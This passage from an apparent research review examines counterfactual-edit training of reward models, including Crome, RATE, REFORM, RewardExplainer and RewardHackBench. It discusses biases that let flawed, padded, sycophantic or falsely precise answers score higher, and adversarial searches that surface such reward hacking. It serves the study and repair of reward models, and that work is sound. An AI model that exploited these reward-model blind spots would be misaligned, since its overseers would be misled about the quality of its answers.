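| Unrelated question and matched content | +0.4 | −1.1 | +13.4 | +5.7 |

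Nearly all the benefit of also teaching the model to ignore style was on Chat Hard. Safety and Reasoning improved about as much from the causal edits alone, so Crome's gains in those categories seem to come from training sensitivity to flaws.

Changing the question may have helped on Chat Hard because it forces the model to use the question when predicting the label. The same two answers appear once with a winner and once as a tie, and only the question differs. Pairs that keep the original question lack this contrast, and they helped much less in this category.

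The reWordBench results fit the loophole described above. The benchmark's harmless changes mostly affect answers that are still on topic, so a model that has learned to ignore style only in irrelevant answers would gain little there. Training on matched content teaches the model to ignore style in relevant answers too. This is only one possible explanation, and the ablation doesn't test it directly.

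### The theorem in the 2025 version

The version of the paper from June 2025 includes a theorem about why editing causal attributes alone might protect a reward model from spurious ones. Srivastava and colleagues consider responses with k causal attributes and ℓ spurious attributes, each equal to +1 or −1, and make these assumptions:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of causal attributes and products of two causal attributes, with most weights equal to zero. The learned reward may also use spurious attributes.
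- Each training pair consists of a response and a copy in which one causal attribute, chosen at random, has flipped. The other causal attributes and all the spurious ones stay the same.
- The learner sees the exact difference in true reward for each of m pairs. Among all the weights that reproduce these differences, it picks those with the smallest total absolute value.

Let θ be the true weights and θ̂ the learned ones. Set aside the largest true weights, up to a fixed fraction of k, and write θ_rest for the others. The theorem states that, with high probability,

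$$\|\theta-\hat\theta\|_2\;\le\; c\,\|\theta_{\text{rest}}\|_1\left(\frac{4}{k}+\sqrt{\frac{8\log(k+\ell)}{m}}\right),$$

where c is a constant. If the true reward uses few enough weights, θ_rest is zero and the learner recovers the reward exactly. Otherwise, the number of spurious attributes matters only through its logarithm, so adding many more of them would raise the bound only slightly.

The guarantee is too loose to be useful for the number of attributes that Crome uses. The proof requires the number of weights set aside to be below k/80. With k = 5, no weights can be set aside, so θ_rest contains every weight. The proof's constant is 4√2, so the bound is at least 4√2 × 4/5, or about 4.5, times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. A learner that set every weight to zero would have an error below this bound. The theorem could still describe a real tendency, but it can't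 explain the experimental results.

The theorem's assumptions also differ from Crome's training. It assumes the exact difference in reward between responses is known, but real labels show only which response is better. It also assumes that causal edits leave spurious attributes unchanged. In practice the edits do change them, which is why the researchers use neutral pairs. The proof does not use these pairs.

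More importantly, the theorem depends on edits along every causal attribute. Suppose the true reward is 2 × accuracy + 1 × genuine citations, and the edits flip only accuracy. Each flip from −1 to +1 raises the reward by 4, so the learner correctly gives accuracy a weight of 2. As in the earlier toy example, the data doesn't determine the weight on citations, and the learner sets it to zero because its training favors small weights. It gives length, a spurious attribute, a weight of zero for the same reason. In this idealized setting, the learner treats a causal attribute that is missing from the list as if it were spurious, so the theorem doesn't protect against flaws in that attribute.

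Omissions are likely in practice, since two oracles don't produce the same list. For 50 UltraFeedback prompts, Srivastava and colleagues compared the five attributes named by Gemini 2.0 Flash with the five named by Google's open model Gemma-3-27B-IT. GPT-5.1 counted an average of about 3.7 overlapping attributes, and Gemini 3 Pro counted about 3.5. The matching was lenient. For a question about simulating genetic mutations in code, all five attributes were counted as overlapping, although two on Gemini 2.0 Flash's list had no match on Gemma's.

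The ICLR version drops the theorem and keeps only a short remark on how the error grows with the number of causal attributes. It lists formal guarantees against spurious attributes as future work. Srivastava and colleagues also word the abstract more cautiously, now describing the attributes as ones that are causally relevant or that the oracle "deems to be" so.

### Flaws that matter whatever the question

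Crome labels two responses a tie when it pairs them with an unrelated question. This assumes that a difference in quality disappears once neither response answers the question. The assumption is reasonable for completeness, since a full account of a play is no more useful than a partial one to someone asking about RS232. It is wrong for a flaw such as abusive language. If only one of the answers about the play insults the reader, the other is still better, but Crome would label the pair a tie.

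The likely effect of such pairs is an inference from the method, because the researchers didn't test it. Suppose a reward model penalizes abuse by the same amount whatever the question, and the training data contains the pair once with its original question and once as a tie. The gap G is then the same in both, and with λ = 1 the two losses add up to

$$-\tfrac{3}{2}\log\sigma(G)-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-G).$$

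This is smallest when σ(G) = 0.75, so the model would settle at a 75% preference for the polite answer. Training on the original pair alone would push the preference toward 100%.

The filter could worsen this problem. Suppose the ordinary model already prefers the polite answer with a probability of 0.9 under either question. Crome then discards the edited pair, because 0.9 is within 0.2 of its target of 1, but keeps the tie, because 0.9 is 0.4 away from its target of 0.5. The only generated pair left for this flaw trains the model to ignore the flaw, and the natural pairs may contain too little abuse to compensate.

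A neural network can avoid this conflict by penalizing abuse only in relevant answers, which would confine the damage to abuse in off-topic answers. The ablation gives some evidence that nothing worse happened, since adding ties on unrelated questions reduced Crome's lead over RRM on Safety only from 13.5 to 13.2 points. But RewardBench's Safety section mostly compares refusals with answers that comply, so it would probably not reveal a greater tolerance for insults.

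False statements are probably a more common case of this problem than abuse, and they raised it in RRM too. Seven of the ten Gemini lists that accompany the comparison of oracles include accuracy or correctness. Crome can label the false claim about a brighter sky as tied with the correct explanation. These ties did no obvious harm on the benchmark either, where the lead on Reasoning was 7.0 points without them and 7.2 with them.

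Developers could test this directly by scoring clean and flawed versions of the same answer against unrelated questions, before and after training. If the score gap shrank for abuse or falsehoods, they could leave edits that add those flaws out of the training pairs labeled as ties. They would first have to list the flaws that matter whatever the question.

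## Can a language model's rewrite change one attribute and nothing else?

Crome's training pairs depend on a language model editing one attribute of a response and leaving the rest alone, which is hard to do. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, the language model rewrote a rejected answer about global warming five times, each time to improve a different attribute, but all five rewrites also removed the answer's broken reference to "Table 1". The rewrites meant to improve accuracy, completeness and clarity also added nearly the same statement about gases trapping heat. A reward model trained on the accuracy pair could therefore learn to judge accuracy, or to penalize missing explanations or broken references.

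### What an ideal edit would keep fixed

Srivastava and colleagues define an ideal counterfactual as the response that the same process would have produced if one causal attribute had a different value. Background influences, such as the writer's habits, stay the same, but other features of the response can change as a result. If explaining the greenhouse effect takes thirty words, the ideal counterfactual can be thirty words longer. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter definition, under which the two responses differ only in the target attribute.

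Often no text meets the stricter definition. Bharadwaj and colleagues illustrate jargon by pairing a plain sentence about exercise and body weight with a technical version that mentions "adipocyte lipolysis", the breakdown of fat in fat cells. The plain sentence leaves out this mechanism, so removing the jargon also removes precision. Their example of padding recommends at least 30 minutes of exercise a day, which some readers would find useful.

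A rewrite can also fail by changing too little. In one of Reber and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o made a negative film review positive by changing "worst movie" to "best movie". But it kept the reviewer's remark about kindly giving the film a 2 instead of a 1, so the rewritten review contradicts itself. To avoid this, GPT-4o would have had to change the rating too.

### How a second rewrite cancels some errors

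RATE measures how much a reward model's score depends on an attribute. Responses with and without the attribute may differ in other ways too, so comparing their average scores may not isolate the attribute's effect. Rewriting each response to flip the attribute is better, but the rewriter also tends to fix spelling and tidy the formatting, so the original is compared with a more polished text.

Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite the rewrite, flipping the attribute back, and compare the two rewritten versions. Write R for the score, y for the original response and Re(y, w) for a rewrite that sets the attribute to w, where 1 means present and 0 means absent. For a response that has the attribute, the two estimates of its effect are

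$$\text{single} = R(y) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)), \qquad \text{RATE} = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0)).$$

For a response without the attribute, RATE flips it on and then off again. Averaging over all the responses gives the overall estimate.

The researchers tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, an attribute that shouldn't matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. The table shows two of these reviews.

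| Original review | Original score | Rewrite | Second rewrite | Single estimate | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0.0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no added typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |

For these two reviews, the single-rewrite estimate averages −1.0 and RATE's averages −0.05. GPT-4o had corrected the typos in the first review, and the single-rewrite estimate wrongly includes the improvement as an effect of the missing vowel. Across the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's stayed near zero.

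To see when the errors cancel, let τ be the true effect of the attribute. Let e₀, e₁ and e₂ be the contributions of everything the rewriter might change by accident, in the original, the rewrite and the second rewrite. For a response that has the attribute,

$$\text{single} = \tau + e_0 - e_1, \qquad \text{RATE} = \tau + e_2 - e_1.$$

RATE is right on average if e₁ and e₂ have the same average. Reber and colleagues prove this under two main assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on whether the rewriter adds or removes the attribute, and their effect on the score must simply add to the attribute's effect.

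Spelling corrections plausibly meet the first assumption, because GPT-4o makes them whichever way it changes the attribute. Changes in length often won't, because adding an accurate explanation makes a response longer and removing it makes the response shorter. One of the paper's examples also seems to break the assumption. Asked to make a response negative, GPT-4o turned a list of what a criminal justice degree can do into a list of what it can't. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then rose to 0.109 after the second rewrite. Both methods estimate the effect of sentiment at about 0.07, but the negative version also no longer answered the question correctly.

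The second assumption fails if, for example, a reward model scores tidy formatting higher only in accurate answers. RATE would then measure the effect of accuracy in tidy, rewritten text, which might differ from the effect of accuracy in the original responses.

*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026), a study of language models that rate scientific papers, suggests that rewriting can have large unintended effects on ratings. Among papers with the lowest original ratings, GPT-5 mini's average rating rose from 3.0 to 5.5 after positive rewrites concerning evidence, and to 5.0 after negative ones. Comparing the negative rewrites with the originals would suggest that weaker rhetoric raises ratings, whereas comparing the two kinds of rewrite shows the expected effect, with the positive ones rated higher. Some of the rise may not come from rewriting, because papers picked for their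 low ratings would probably score higher on a second reading anyway.

When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than the simple comparison of averages suggested. They conclude that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This seems too strong as a general claim, because Bharadwaj and colleagues made their test pairs with RATE's double rewrites, and reward models still chose the longer version much more often than people did.

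### Marks of rewriting in training pairs

RATE's correction applies to an average, but training uses each pair separately. Developers could train on pairs in which both versions are rewrites. However, Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites only for testing, and Crome pairs an original response with a single rewrite.

Crome has some protection against teaching a reward model to favor the marks of rewriting, because it labels rewrites of chosen responses as worse than the originals and rewrites of rejected responses as better. With equal numbers of each, those marks would not predict the label. Crome's filter could upset this balance. If the ordinary reward model scores polished text higher, it will already rank many of the better-labeled rewrites above their originals, and the filter will drop those pairs. Most of the remaining rewrites would then be labeled worse, which might correct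 the model's bias toward polish or reverse it.

Srivastava and colleagues also describe training on a second rewrite. The oracle makes a response worse and then tries to restore it, and the restored version is paired with the original and labeled a tie. If the restoration is complete, this teaches the reward model to ignore traces left by rewriting.

The researchers checked Crome's edits for two familiar side effects, changes in length and in flattery. The two responses in an edited pair tended to be closer in length than those in a natural pair. Sycophancy ratings from GPT-4.1 mini showed that improving the rejected responses had not made them more flattering. These results are reassuring, but they cover only the two side effects the researchers thought to check.

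### Three safeguards

Crome uses a language model to verify each edit. The verifier receives the question, both versions of the response, and a list of things that raise or lower the target attribute. It should reject an edit that changes anything else, but its prompt doesn't include the lists for the other four attributes. In the global warming example, it passed the accuracy edit that also removed the broken reference, even though the oracle had listed such references as a clarity flaw. The same model seems to serve as both oracle and verifier, so it may miss the same mistake twice.

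A rule-based program can remove bullet points or add quotation marks without leaving traces of a language model's style, and many of the edits in reWordBench work this way. But it is hard to write a rule that makes a sound argument subtly unsound, so rules are more useful for making neutral pairs than for adding flaws. Simple checks on the edited text can also fail. For example, DynaCF checks how many words an edit shares with the original, and deleting "not" would barely change that count.

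In *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a language model first quotes the short passages that show a behavior. Using a separate prompt, an editor then changes those passages and should touch other text only where the answer would otherwise become incoherent. The method discards behaviors that don't clearly distinguish the two responses in a pair. Two language models graded the edits from 1 to 10 on a sample of 50 response pairs.

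| Editing method | Judge | Adding a behavior | Removing a behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 |
| With extracted evidence | GPT-5-mini | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| Direct instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 |
| With extracted evidence | GPT-4.1-mini | 9.49 | 9.19 |

The evidence helped mainly with removing behaviors, which makes sense because a behavior that is already present can be located in the text. The scores may be too high, since GPT-5-mini graded its own edits and no person graded them.

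The paper's examples contain side effects that a high score could hide. One edit, meant to make an answer mention its source, changed "FM system" to "According to the statement, FM systems". This also corrected the grammar, and the reward model's score rose by 1.2. Another edit, meant to put the direct answer first in a confused response about why cattle can fly, added "No—cattle cannot fly" and raised the score by 2.7. The original response suggested that cattle have wings, so the edit also added a clear correct answer. In a better response to the same question, moving the correct answer from the start to the end lowered the score by only 1.3.

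### Whether the edited response is really worse

Even a well-controlled edit can get the wrong label. In the global warming example, the less concise version of the chosen answer explains that greenhouse gases absorb infrared radiation and keep it from escaping into space. Someone who wanted a short table might find this unnecessary, while someone curious about the cause would find it helpful. Crome labels the longer version worse in either case. Yet the oracle gave completeness two and a half times the importance of conciseness, so the label may be wrong even by the oracle's own standard. (The same version also contains the contradiction about sunlight, which counts against it.)

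The meaning of the label is unclear in one example from He and colleagues. The user asks what accuracy to expect from a model after an update, and the edited answer adds a claim of "roughly 80–90%" confidence in its estimate. The researchers treat this as a way of sounding credible without adding substance. But nothing in the question supports that figure, so the edit also invents a fact. A reward model trained against such answers might learn to penalize either invented precision or honest statements of uncertainty.

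He and colleagues filtered their training pairs to ensure the chosen response was still better, and used GPT-4o both to write the rewrites and to validate them. A language model's own preferences can distort this kind of check. As described earlier, GPT-4o and two other chatbots chose sycophantic responses far more often than people did, so they might be poor judges of whether added flattery has made a response worse.

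Other cases may have no agreed answer to check against. In one RewardBench prompt, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbor about a shared fence, and the benchmark labels a refusal as the better response. Crome, RRM and the plain reward model all scored a draft with disclaimers higher, and Srivastava and colleagues call this a subjective boundary case. An oracle told to improve helpfulness would probably write the draft, while one told to improve caution might write the refusal. Each edit could improve its intended attribute without showing which response is better overall.

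### Can a reward model outperform its oracle?

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether Crome merely copies its oracle. They had two oracles judge RewardBench pairs directly, without lists of attributes, and compared the results with those of reward models trained on each oracle's edits.

| Category | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Crome with Gemini | Gemma-3-27B-IT | Crome with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
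| Chat | 93.58% | 97.49% | 93.85% | 97.21% |
| Chat Hard | 69.08% | 72.70% | 66.45% | 68.75% |
| Safety | 86.28% | 86.96% | 86.08% | 83.51% |
| Reasoning | 90.91% | 94.55% | 85.45% | 91.13% |
| Average | 84.96% | 87.90% | 82.96% | 85.20% |

The trained models outscored their oracles by 2.9 and 2.2 points on average, but on Safety, the model trained with Gemma scored 2.6 points below Gemma.

The weaker oracle, Gemma, also produced smaller gains. Crome led RRM by 2.6 points on RewardBench and 3.2 on reWordBench with Gemma, compared with 5.3 and 8.4 with Gemini. Gemma both listed the attributes and wrote the edits, so the comparison doesn't show which task mattered more.

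Srivastava and colleagues argue that reward models can outperform their oracles because a language model does not always use what it has learned. An oracle may miss an arithmetic error when judging two long answers but still be able to insert one when asked. Training on many such edits can make a reward model better at detecting errors that its oracle detects only some of the time.

The natural pairs also contribute to the 2.9-point lead over Gemini. About a third of that lead comes from Chat, where the plain reward model, trained without any edits, already scored 97.9%.

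Neither explanation requires the reward model to detect a type of flaw that its oracle never lists. Suppose 90 of a benchmark's 100 pairs involve flaws on the oracle's lists and the other 10 involve unlisted flaws. If the oracle judges 80 of the 90 correctly and guesses on the other 10, it scores about 85. A reward model that judges 84 of the 90 correctly and also guesses on the other 10 scores about 89. Even if training made it worse on unlisted flaws, so that it got only 3 of those 10 right, it would score 87, still higher than its oracle. Researchers would have to score the pairs with unlisted flaws separately to find out whether the reward model has learned to detect them.

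### What the oracles leave out

Comparing Gemini's and Gemma's lists gives some idea of how much one oracle misses. By GPT-5.1's count, the two lists shared about 3.7 attributes on average and together contained about 6.3 different ones, so each oracle left out about 1.3 that the other listed as important. For a technical question about speeding up neural networks, for example, Gemini listed accuracy, but GPT-5.1 found no match for it on Gemma's list.

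Overlap between the two oracles' lists can't reveal an attribute that both miss. For one user's request for a 100-word article about learning JavaScript, the lists shared four attributes, including clarity and examples. Neither list explicitly included the word limit, although Gemma's "format" might cover it. If it doesn't, edits based on either list would not directly teach a reward model to penalize a 300-word article.

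Crome's prompt may encourage such omissions because an oracle must list exactly five attributes that don't overlap and that depend largely on the question. These rules suit requirements such as a table or working code, but they may discourage an oracle from listing flaws that matter for almost any question, such as invented sources or insults. None of the 20 printed lists includes safety or tone, which is understandable for harmless questions, though these can still get insulting answers. A second oracle would help only with flaws that it lists and the first one misses.

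## Can the list of flaws be extended automatically?

Developers can start from the reward model's mistakes instead of an oracle's list of attributes. They search for responses that the model scores wrongly, turn them into labeled pairs, retrain the model, and repeat the search on the retrained model.

Hand-picked lists of biases seem to miss many. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured five strong reward models and found that biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence persisted despite earlier attempts to fix them. It also found new biases toward the styles of particular language models and new biases related to the order of answers.

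*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* describes a full loop of finding flaws and retraining the reward model. In each round, the researchers trained a language model to write responses that the target reward model scored high and a second reward model scored low. They added about 1,000 of these to the training data as rejected responses and trained a new reward model from scratch. They stopped after two rounds because the search no longer found such responses.

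If the search finds no failures, some may still remain, because it relies on disagreement between two reward models and is unlikely to find a flaw that both overlook. In a test with simulated preferences, disagreement correlated with quality at −0.70 among responses the search produced, but at only −0.05 among ordinary responses. Disagreement therefore seems to be a better sign of extreme failures than of subtle ones, which it detects poorly.

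### Steering a language model toward misjudged responses

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, search for failures in both directions. Take a natural pair with chosen response y₊ and rejected response y₋. A failure is either a new good response y₊′ that scores below the rejected one, or a new bad response y₋′ that scores above the chosen one:

$$r(x,y_+') < r(x,y_-) \quad\text{or}\quad r(x,y_+) < r(x,y_-').$$

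To find good responses with low scores, the researchers take a language model that tends to write good responses and use the reward model's scores to steer it toward low-scoring ones. To find bad responses with high scores, they take a model that tends to write bad responses and steer it toward high-scoring ones. They label each response good or bad according to which language model wrote it, so nobody has to name an attribute.

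The method, called REFORM, looks for failures only around the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work suggests influence training most. It adds two new responses for each of these pairs, so the training set grows by about 10%, from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs on one dataset. RRM's prompt-swapping needed 340,296 pairs on the same dataset.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the retrained models by adding padding to good responses, or by repeating, misspelling or capitalizing harmful words in them. On average, these changes lowered the retrained models' accuracy less than that of ordinary reward models or RRM, although capitalization was a partial exception. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, which is a difference of three and nine pairs out of 512. The tests with altered responses mostly measure over-sensitivity,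 because the changes don't add new flaws to the good responses.

The original data was essential. When the researchers fine-tuned an already trained reward model on the failures alone, its accuracy fell from 68.8% to 51.5%, close to chance. Every failure pair contradicts the model's judgment, so training only on these pairs may teach it to reverse preferences that were mostly right.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a failure. In one example, a user asks for help with a cyberattack. The reward model gave −1.2 to a refusal full of misspellings and stray capitals, and 2.1 to a fluent answer that complied. Training on this pair raises the reward for refusing but also lowers the reward for tidy writing. Pathmanathan and Huang accept this, arguing that readability is mainly the job of the language model that writes the responses. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, by contrast, counts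 high scores for responses without punctuation as failures. A reward model could fit both sets of training pairs by penalizing messy text a little and harmful help a lot, but the two sets push its treatment of messy text in opposite directions.

Pathmanathan and Huang point out that their search finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them. A developer who wants to know what the examples have in common needs another method.

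### Proposing and testing biases in words

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to guess which features of an answer raise a reward model's score. They wrote 20 topics, such as medical advice and opinions on politics, and generated user prompts for each. Six open language models answered the prompts, and the reward model scored the answers. Another language model then read groups of answers with their scores and proposed features that might explain the high scores.

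To test a feature A, a language model creates counterfactual pairs by adding it to answers. The researchers then compute two numbers. R(A) is the average rise in the reward model's score when the feature is present, and J(A) is how often a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature. They call the feature a bias if

$$R(A) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad J(A) < 0.5.$$

The most promising features advance to the next round, where a language model proposes variations on them. After the last round, three different rewriting models repeat the test on new prompts, which reduces the chance that one model's writing style explains the result.

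The researchers applied this to Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which led RewardBench 2 at the time. The search produced 17 candidate biases in 7 of the 20 topics, and a final test confirmed 10 of them. The table shows five of the confirmed biases, with ranges across the three rewriting models.

| Added feature | Topic | Rise in score | Judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Political opinions | 1.0 to 1.3 | 2% |
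| Unsourced quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | 1.1 to 1.3 | 8% to 18% |
| Claim to keep learning from interactions | The model's own consciousness | 0.6 to 1.0 | 11% to 12% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | 2.5 to 3.2 | 17% to 26% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | 0.1 to 1.9 | 21% to 57% |

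Probably no one would put triple spaces on a list of likely biases, but the search found them indirectly. One sampled answer contained a typo, so the language model first proposed spelling errors, which lowered the score. Variations on that idea led to repeated words, then extra spaces, and finally triple spaces.

The bias also depends heavily on the topic. Triple spaces raised the score by 2.4 for questions about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.7 for requests to draft a work email. Averaged over all 20 topics, the effect is only about +0.07, so a test on a broad mix of prompts would probably have missed it.

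Following up on the invented quotations, Wang and colleagues found a more serious problem, a flaw that raised the reward model's score instead of just going undetected. When they added specific, subtly false details to answers about made-up events, the score rose by 2.5 on average, though the judge preferred the version with false details only 16% of the time.

Some of the other findings are more debatable. Suggesting professional help to someone in distress may be unnecessary in an answer about contrails, but many people would not call it a fault. The researchers used the judge's preference as a proxy for people's, and they removed candidates they did not consider undesirable. A fully automatic loop would lack this manual filtering and might train a reward model to penalize reasonable advice. Wang and colleagues did not retrain the reward model, so their work covers only the first half of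 the loop.

### From explanations to training pairs

RewardExplainer, a method from He and colleagues, trains a language model to explain why a reward model scored one response above another. Each explanation names a behavior, which the researchers call a mechanism, that should be stronger in the higher-scoring response.

Each mechanism is tested with two edits. Adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring response should lower its score. Mechanisms that pass both tests become the preferred examples in a further round of training, and the rest become the rejected ones.

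This training helped, but many explanations still fail. With one explainer, it raised the share of mechanisms that passed both tests from 32% to 48% for a reward model called FsfairX. The share was 36% for explanations from GPT-4o. If edits moved the score up or down at random, about 25% would pass.

To look for biases, He and colleagues took 50 response pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B. They kept a mechanism only if it passed both tests and came from a pair on which the reward model disagreed with the human label. GPT-5.5 then merged the remaining mechanisms into six:

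- padding an answer with restatements
- using more polished or technical wording
- repeating the user's details back to them
- bringing in related topics that the user didn't ask about
- sounding more definite
- adding precise-looking statements of uncertainty

These six may be based on little evidence. If the reward model disagreed with people on 30% of the pairs, for instance, all six would come from about 15 pairs.

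For each mechanism, the researchers sampled 500 natural pairs and had GPT-4o add the behavior to the rejected response. As in Bharadwaj and colleagues' method, the reward model learns to prefer the original chosen response to this rewrite. Only 775 of the 3,000 pairs passed GPT-4o's checks on quality and on whether the behavior appeared only in the rewrite. The researchers mixed these with an equal number of general preference pairs. They also trained a control model on the same total number of pairs, all of them general.

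### Results on RewardHackBench

He and colleagues tested the repaired models on RewardHackBench, a benchmark that *HARVE* introduced. Each of its 1,203 pairs contains a good response and a worse one that a reward model might still score highly. For 784 of the pairs, two attorneys wrote or revised questions and good answers about law and compliance, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to add one flaw while keeping its length and structure. Law students then reviewed these pairs. The other 419 come from RewardBench's Chat Hard section. A model's result is the percentage of the 967 test pairs in which it scores the better response higher.

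The table shows the results for RM-Mistral-7B. The last column gives the difference from the control as a number of test pairs, calculated from the percentages.

| Category | Test pairs | Base | Control | Repaired | Repaired minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface (fake or useless citations, legal jargon) | 198 | 81.31% | 86.36% | 83.33% | −6 pairs |
| Broken reasoning | 140 | 77.86% | 79.29% | 84.29% | +7 pairs |
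| Sycophantic | 210 | 77.62% | 72.38% | 78.57% | +13 pairs |
| Off-topic | 226 | 47.35% | 69.47% | 74.34% | +11 pairs |
| Style over substance | 193 | 72.02% | 75.65% | 75.13% | −1 pair |
| Overall | 967 | 70.22% | 76.22% | 78.70% | +24 pairs |

The repair raised the overall score by 8.5 points, but general preference data alone raised it by 6.0, so the targeted pairs account for about 2.5 points. They gave no advantage over the control in the style category, where one might most expect it, although the worse responses there also contain factual errors or fail to follow instructions. Over half of the 24 pairs come from the sycophantic category, where the repaired model did better mainly because the control's score fell.

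Among the held-out flaws, the gain on broken reasoning is the most interesting, because the six mechanisms are stylistic and none of the edits was meant to break an argument. The results for all three reward models are mixed.

| Reward model | Overall: base, control, repaired | Broken reasoning: base, control, repaired |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.22%, 76.22%, 78.70% | 77.86%, 79.29%, 84.29% |
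| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 70.22%, 74.77%, 77.84% | 77.14%, 77.14%, 81.43% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.94%, 77.56%, 77.97% | 77.86%, 77.86%, 77.86% |

The category is narrower than its name suggests, with only two legal flaws: leaving out one element of a legal test, and stating that the wrong party bears the burden of proof. *HARVE* reports that the unmodified RM-Mistral-7B already ranked every burden-of-proof pair correctly but only 58.6% of the missing-element pairs. Almost all the room for improvement was therefore in the missing-element flaw, which had 70 test pairs.

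The rise on two models suggests that training against stylistic biases can help a reward model detect an omission. This could happen if the model already had a weak preference for the complete answer, but polish outweighed it. The padded-rewrite example showed how training pairs that target style can also raise the weight on accuracy.

GPT-4o kept only pairs in which the chosen response was clearly better in substance, but the control pairs were not filtered this way. The repaired model may instead have learned about reasoning from these clearer differences in content, with the stylistic edits contributing little. A control trained on the same 775 pairs before GPT-4o edited them would separate the two effects.

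The benchmark's answers with a missing element are as long as the originals on average, so other text must have replaced what was removed. If GPT-5-mini added restatements, a reward model trained to penalize padding could pick the complete answer without detecting the omission.

The gain may also be partly noise. He and colleagues repeated the explainer's training with three random seeds but report no repeated runs or significance tests for the repaired reward models. The seven-pair gain over the control is small, and the two papers' scores for the unmodified RM-Mistral-7B differ by two pairs in this category and eight overall. The Skywork model's score did not change, which could be because the repair transferred less well, its set of targeted pairs was smaller (528), or it had less style bias to remove.

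### Flaws that barely move the score

These searches mostly find things that a reward model wrongly rewards. A flaw that the model misses is harder to find, because adding it hardly changes the score.

Suppose one answer about a medicine gives the correct dose in plain language and scores 1.0. Another gives the wrong dose politely and scores 1.3. People prefer the first answer, so the reward model has made a mistake. The table shows the results of RewardExplainer's test for two possible explanations, assuming politeness adds 0.3 to the score and the dose has no effect.

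| Proposed reason for the higher score | Add it to the first answer | Remove it from the second answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is polite | 1.0 → 1.3 | 1.3 → 1.0 | Passes |
| The answer gives the wrong dose | 1.0 → 1.0 | 1.3 → 1.3 | Fails |

The test correctly rules out the wrong dose as the cause of the higher score, which is what it was designed to check. But the resulting edits would target politeness. If training removed only the preference for politeness, the two answers would score the same, and the wrong dose would still not lower the score.

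Wang and colleagues' criterion excludes such flaws too. A wrong dose with an R(A) of zero does not count as a bias, even if the judge penalizes it every time. A developer could instead keep features that the judge penalizes heavily but that don't affect the reward model's score, though a language model would still have to propose them. In a test with planted biases, the proposal step could find features that had little effect on the score, but it rarely proposed features that were very rare or very common in the sampled answers. It also can't propose a feature that never appears in them.

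Pathmanathan and Huang's search is somewhat more likely to include flaws that the reward model misses, because it starts from a language model that tends to write bad responses. Some of those responses may contain such a flaw along with a feature that raises the score. But the score guides the steering, so the steering doesn't tend to introduce flaws that the reward model misses.

RewardHackBench shows that testing reward models directly can reveal which flaws they miss. On average, the eight reward models tested in *HARVE* ranked 97% of the burden-of-proof pairs correctly but only 62% of the missing-element pairs. The benchmark revealed this difference because people had chosen both flaws in advance and had a language model write them into good answers. A developer could automate the choice of flaws by generating many kinds of flawed copies and keeping those whose scores fall least below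 the original's, but the search would cover only the kinds of flaw that the generator produces.

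## What did earlier language research find about features that were never edited?

Any list of flaws leaves some out, so it matters how training on the listed flaws affects a reward model's ability to detect the others. Researchers studied this in text classifiers before anyone applied the method to reward models. They trained a classifier on one kind of edit and tested it on other kinds, which few reward-model studies do.

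### Training on one kind of edit

Joshi and He begin with the linear classifier described earlier, in which editors change only some of the causal features. Let m be the share of the causal signal that the edited features carry. Error is the mean squared difference between the classifier's output and that of an ideal classifier, which uses every causal feature and no spurious ones. If causal and spurious signals are equally strong in the training data, then

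$$\text{error without edits} = \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{error with edits} = \frac{1-m}{2(1+m)}.$$

Without edits, the classifier gives spurious features as much weight as causal ones. When it is trained with edits, it gives no weight to the spurious features, but also none to the causal features that were not edited. The error falls to zero at m = 1, but at m = 0.2 it is 1/3, twice as large as with no edits.

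Under these formulas, edits help only if m is above 50%. The paper gives the threshold of about 77% quoted earlier because its proof treats edited and unedited causal features as uncorrelated in the test data. They are correlated because both follow the label, and adding the missing term lowers the threshold to 50%. The paper's qualitative conclusion still holds, but the edits don't need to cover as much as it suggests.

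Joshi and He then tested real classifiers on natural language inference, the task of classifying whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Suppose the premise describes a woman with two children who are eating pizza. The hypothesis that two children are eating is true, and an editor can make it false by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". A classifier trained only on edits to verbs may learn to use the verb and ignore the number.

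The researchers sorted crowd workers' edits into six types:

- **negation**: adding or removing a word such as "not"
- **quantifier**: changing a word for a number or amount
- **lexical**: replacing a few words with others of the same part of speech
- **insert**: only adding words
- **delete**: only removing words
- **resemantic**: replacing a short phrase without changing the structure of the rest of the sentence

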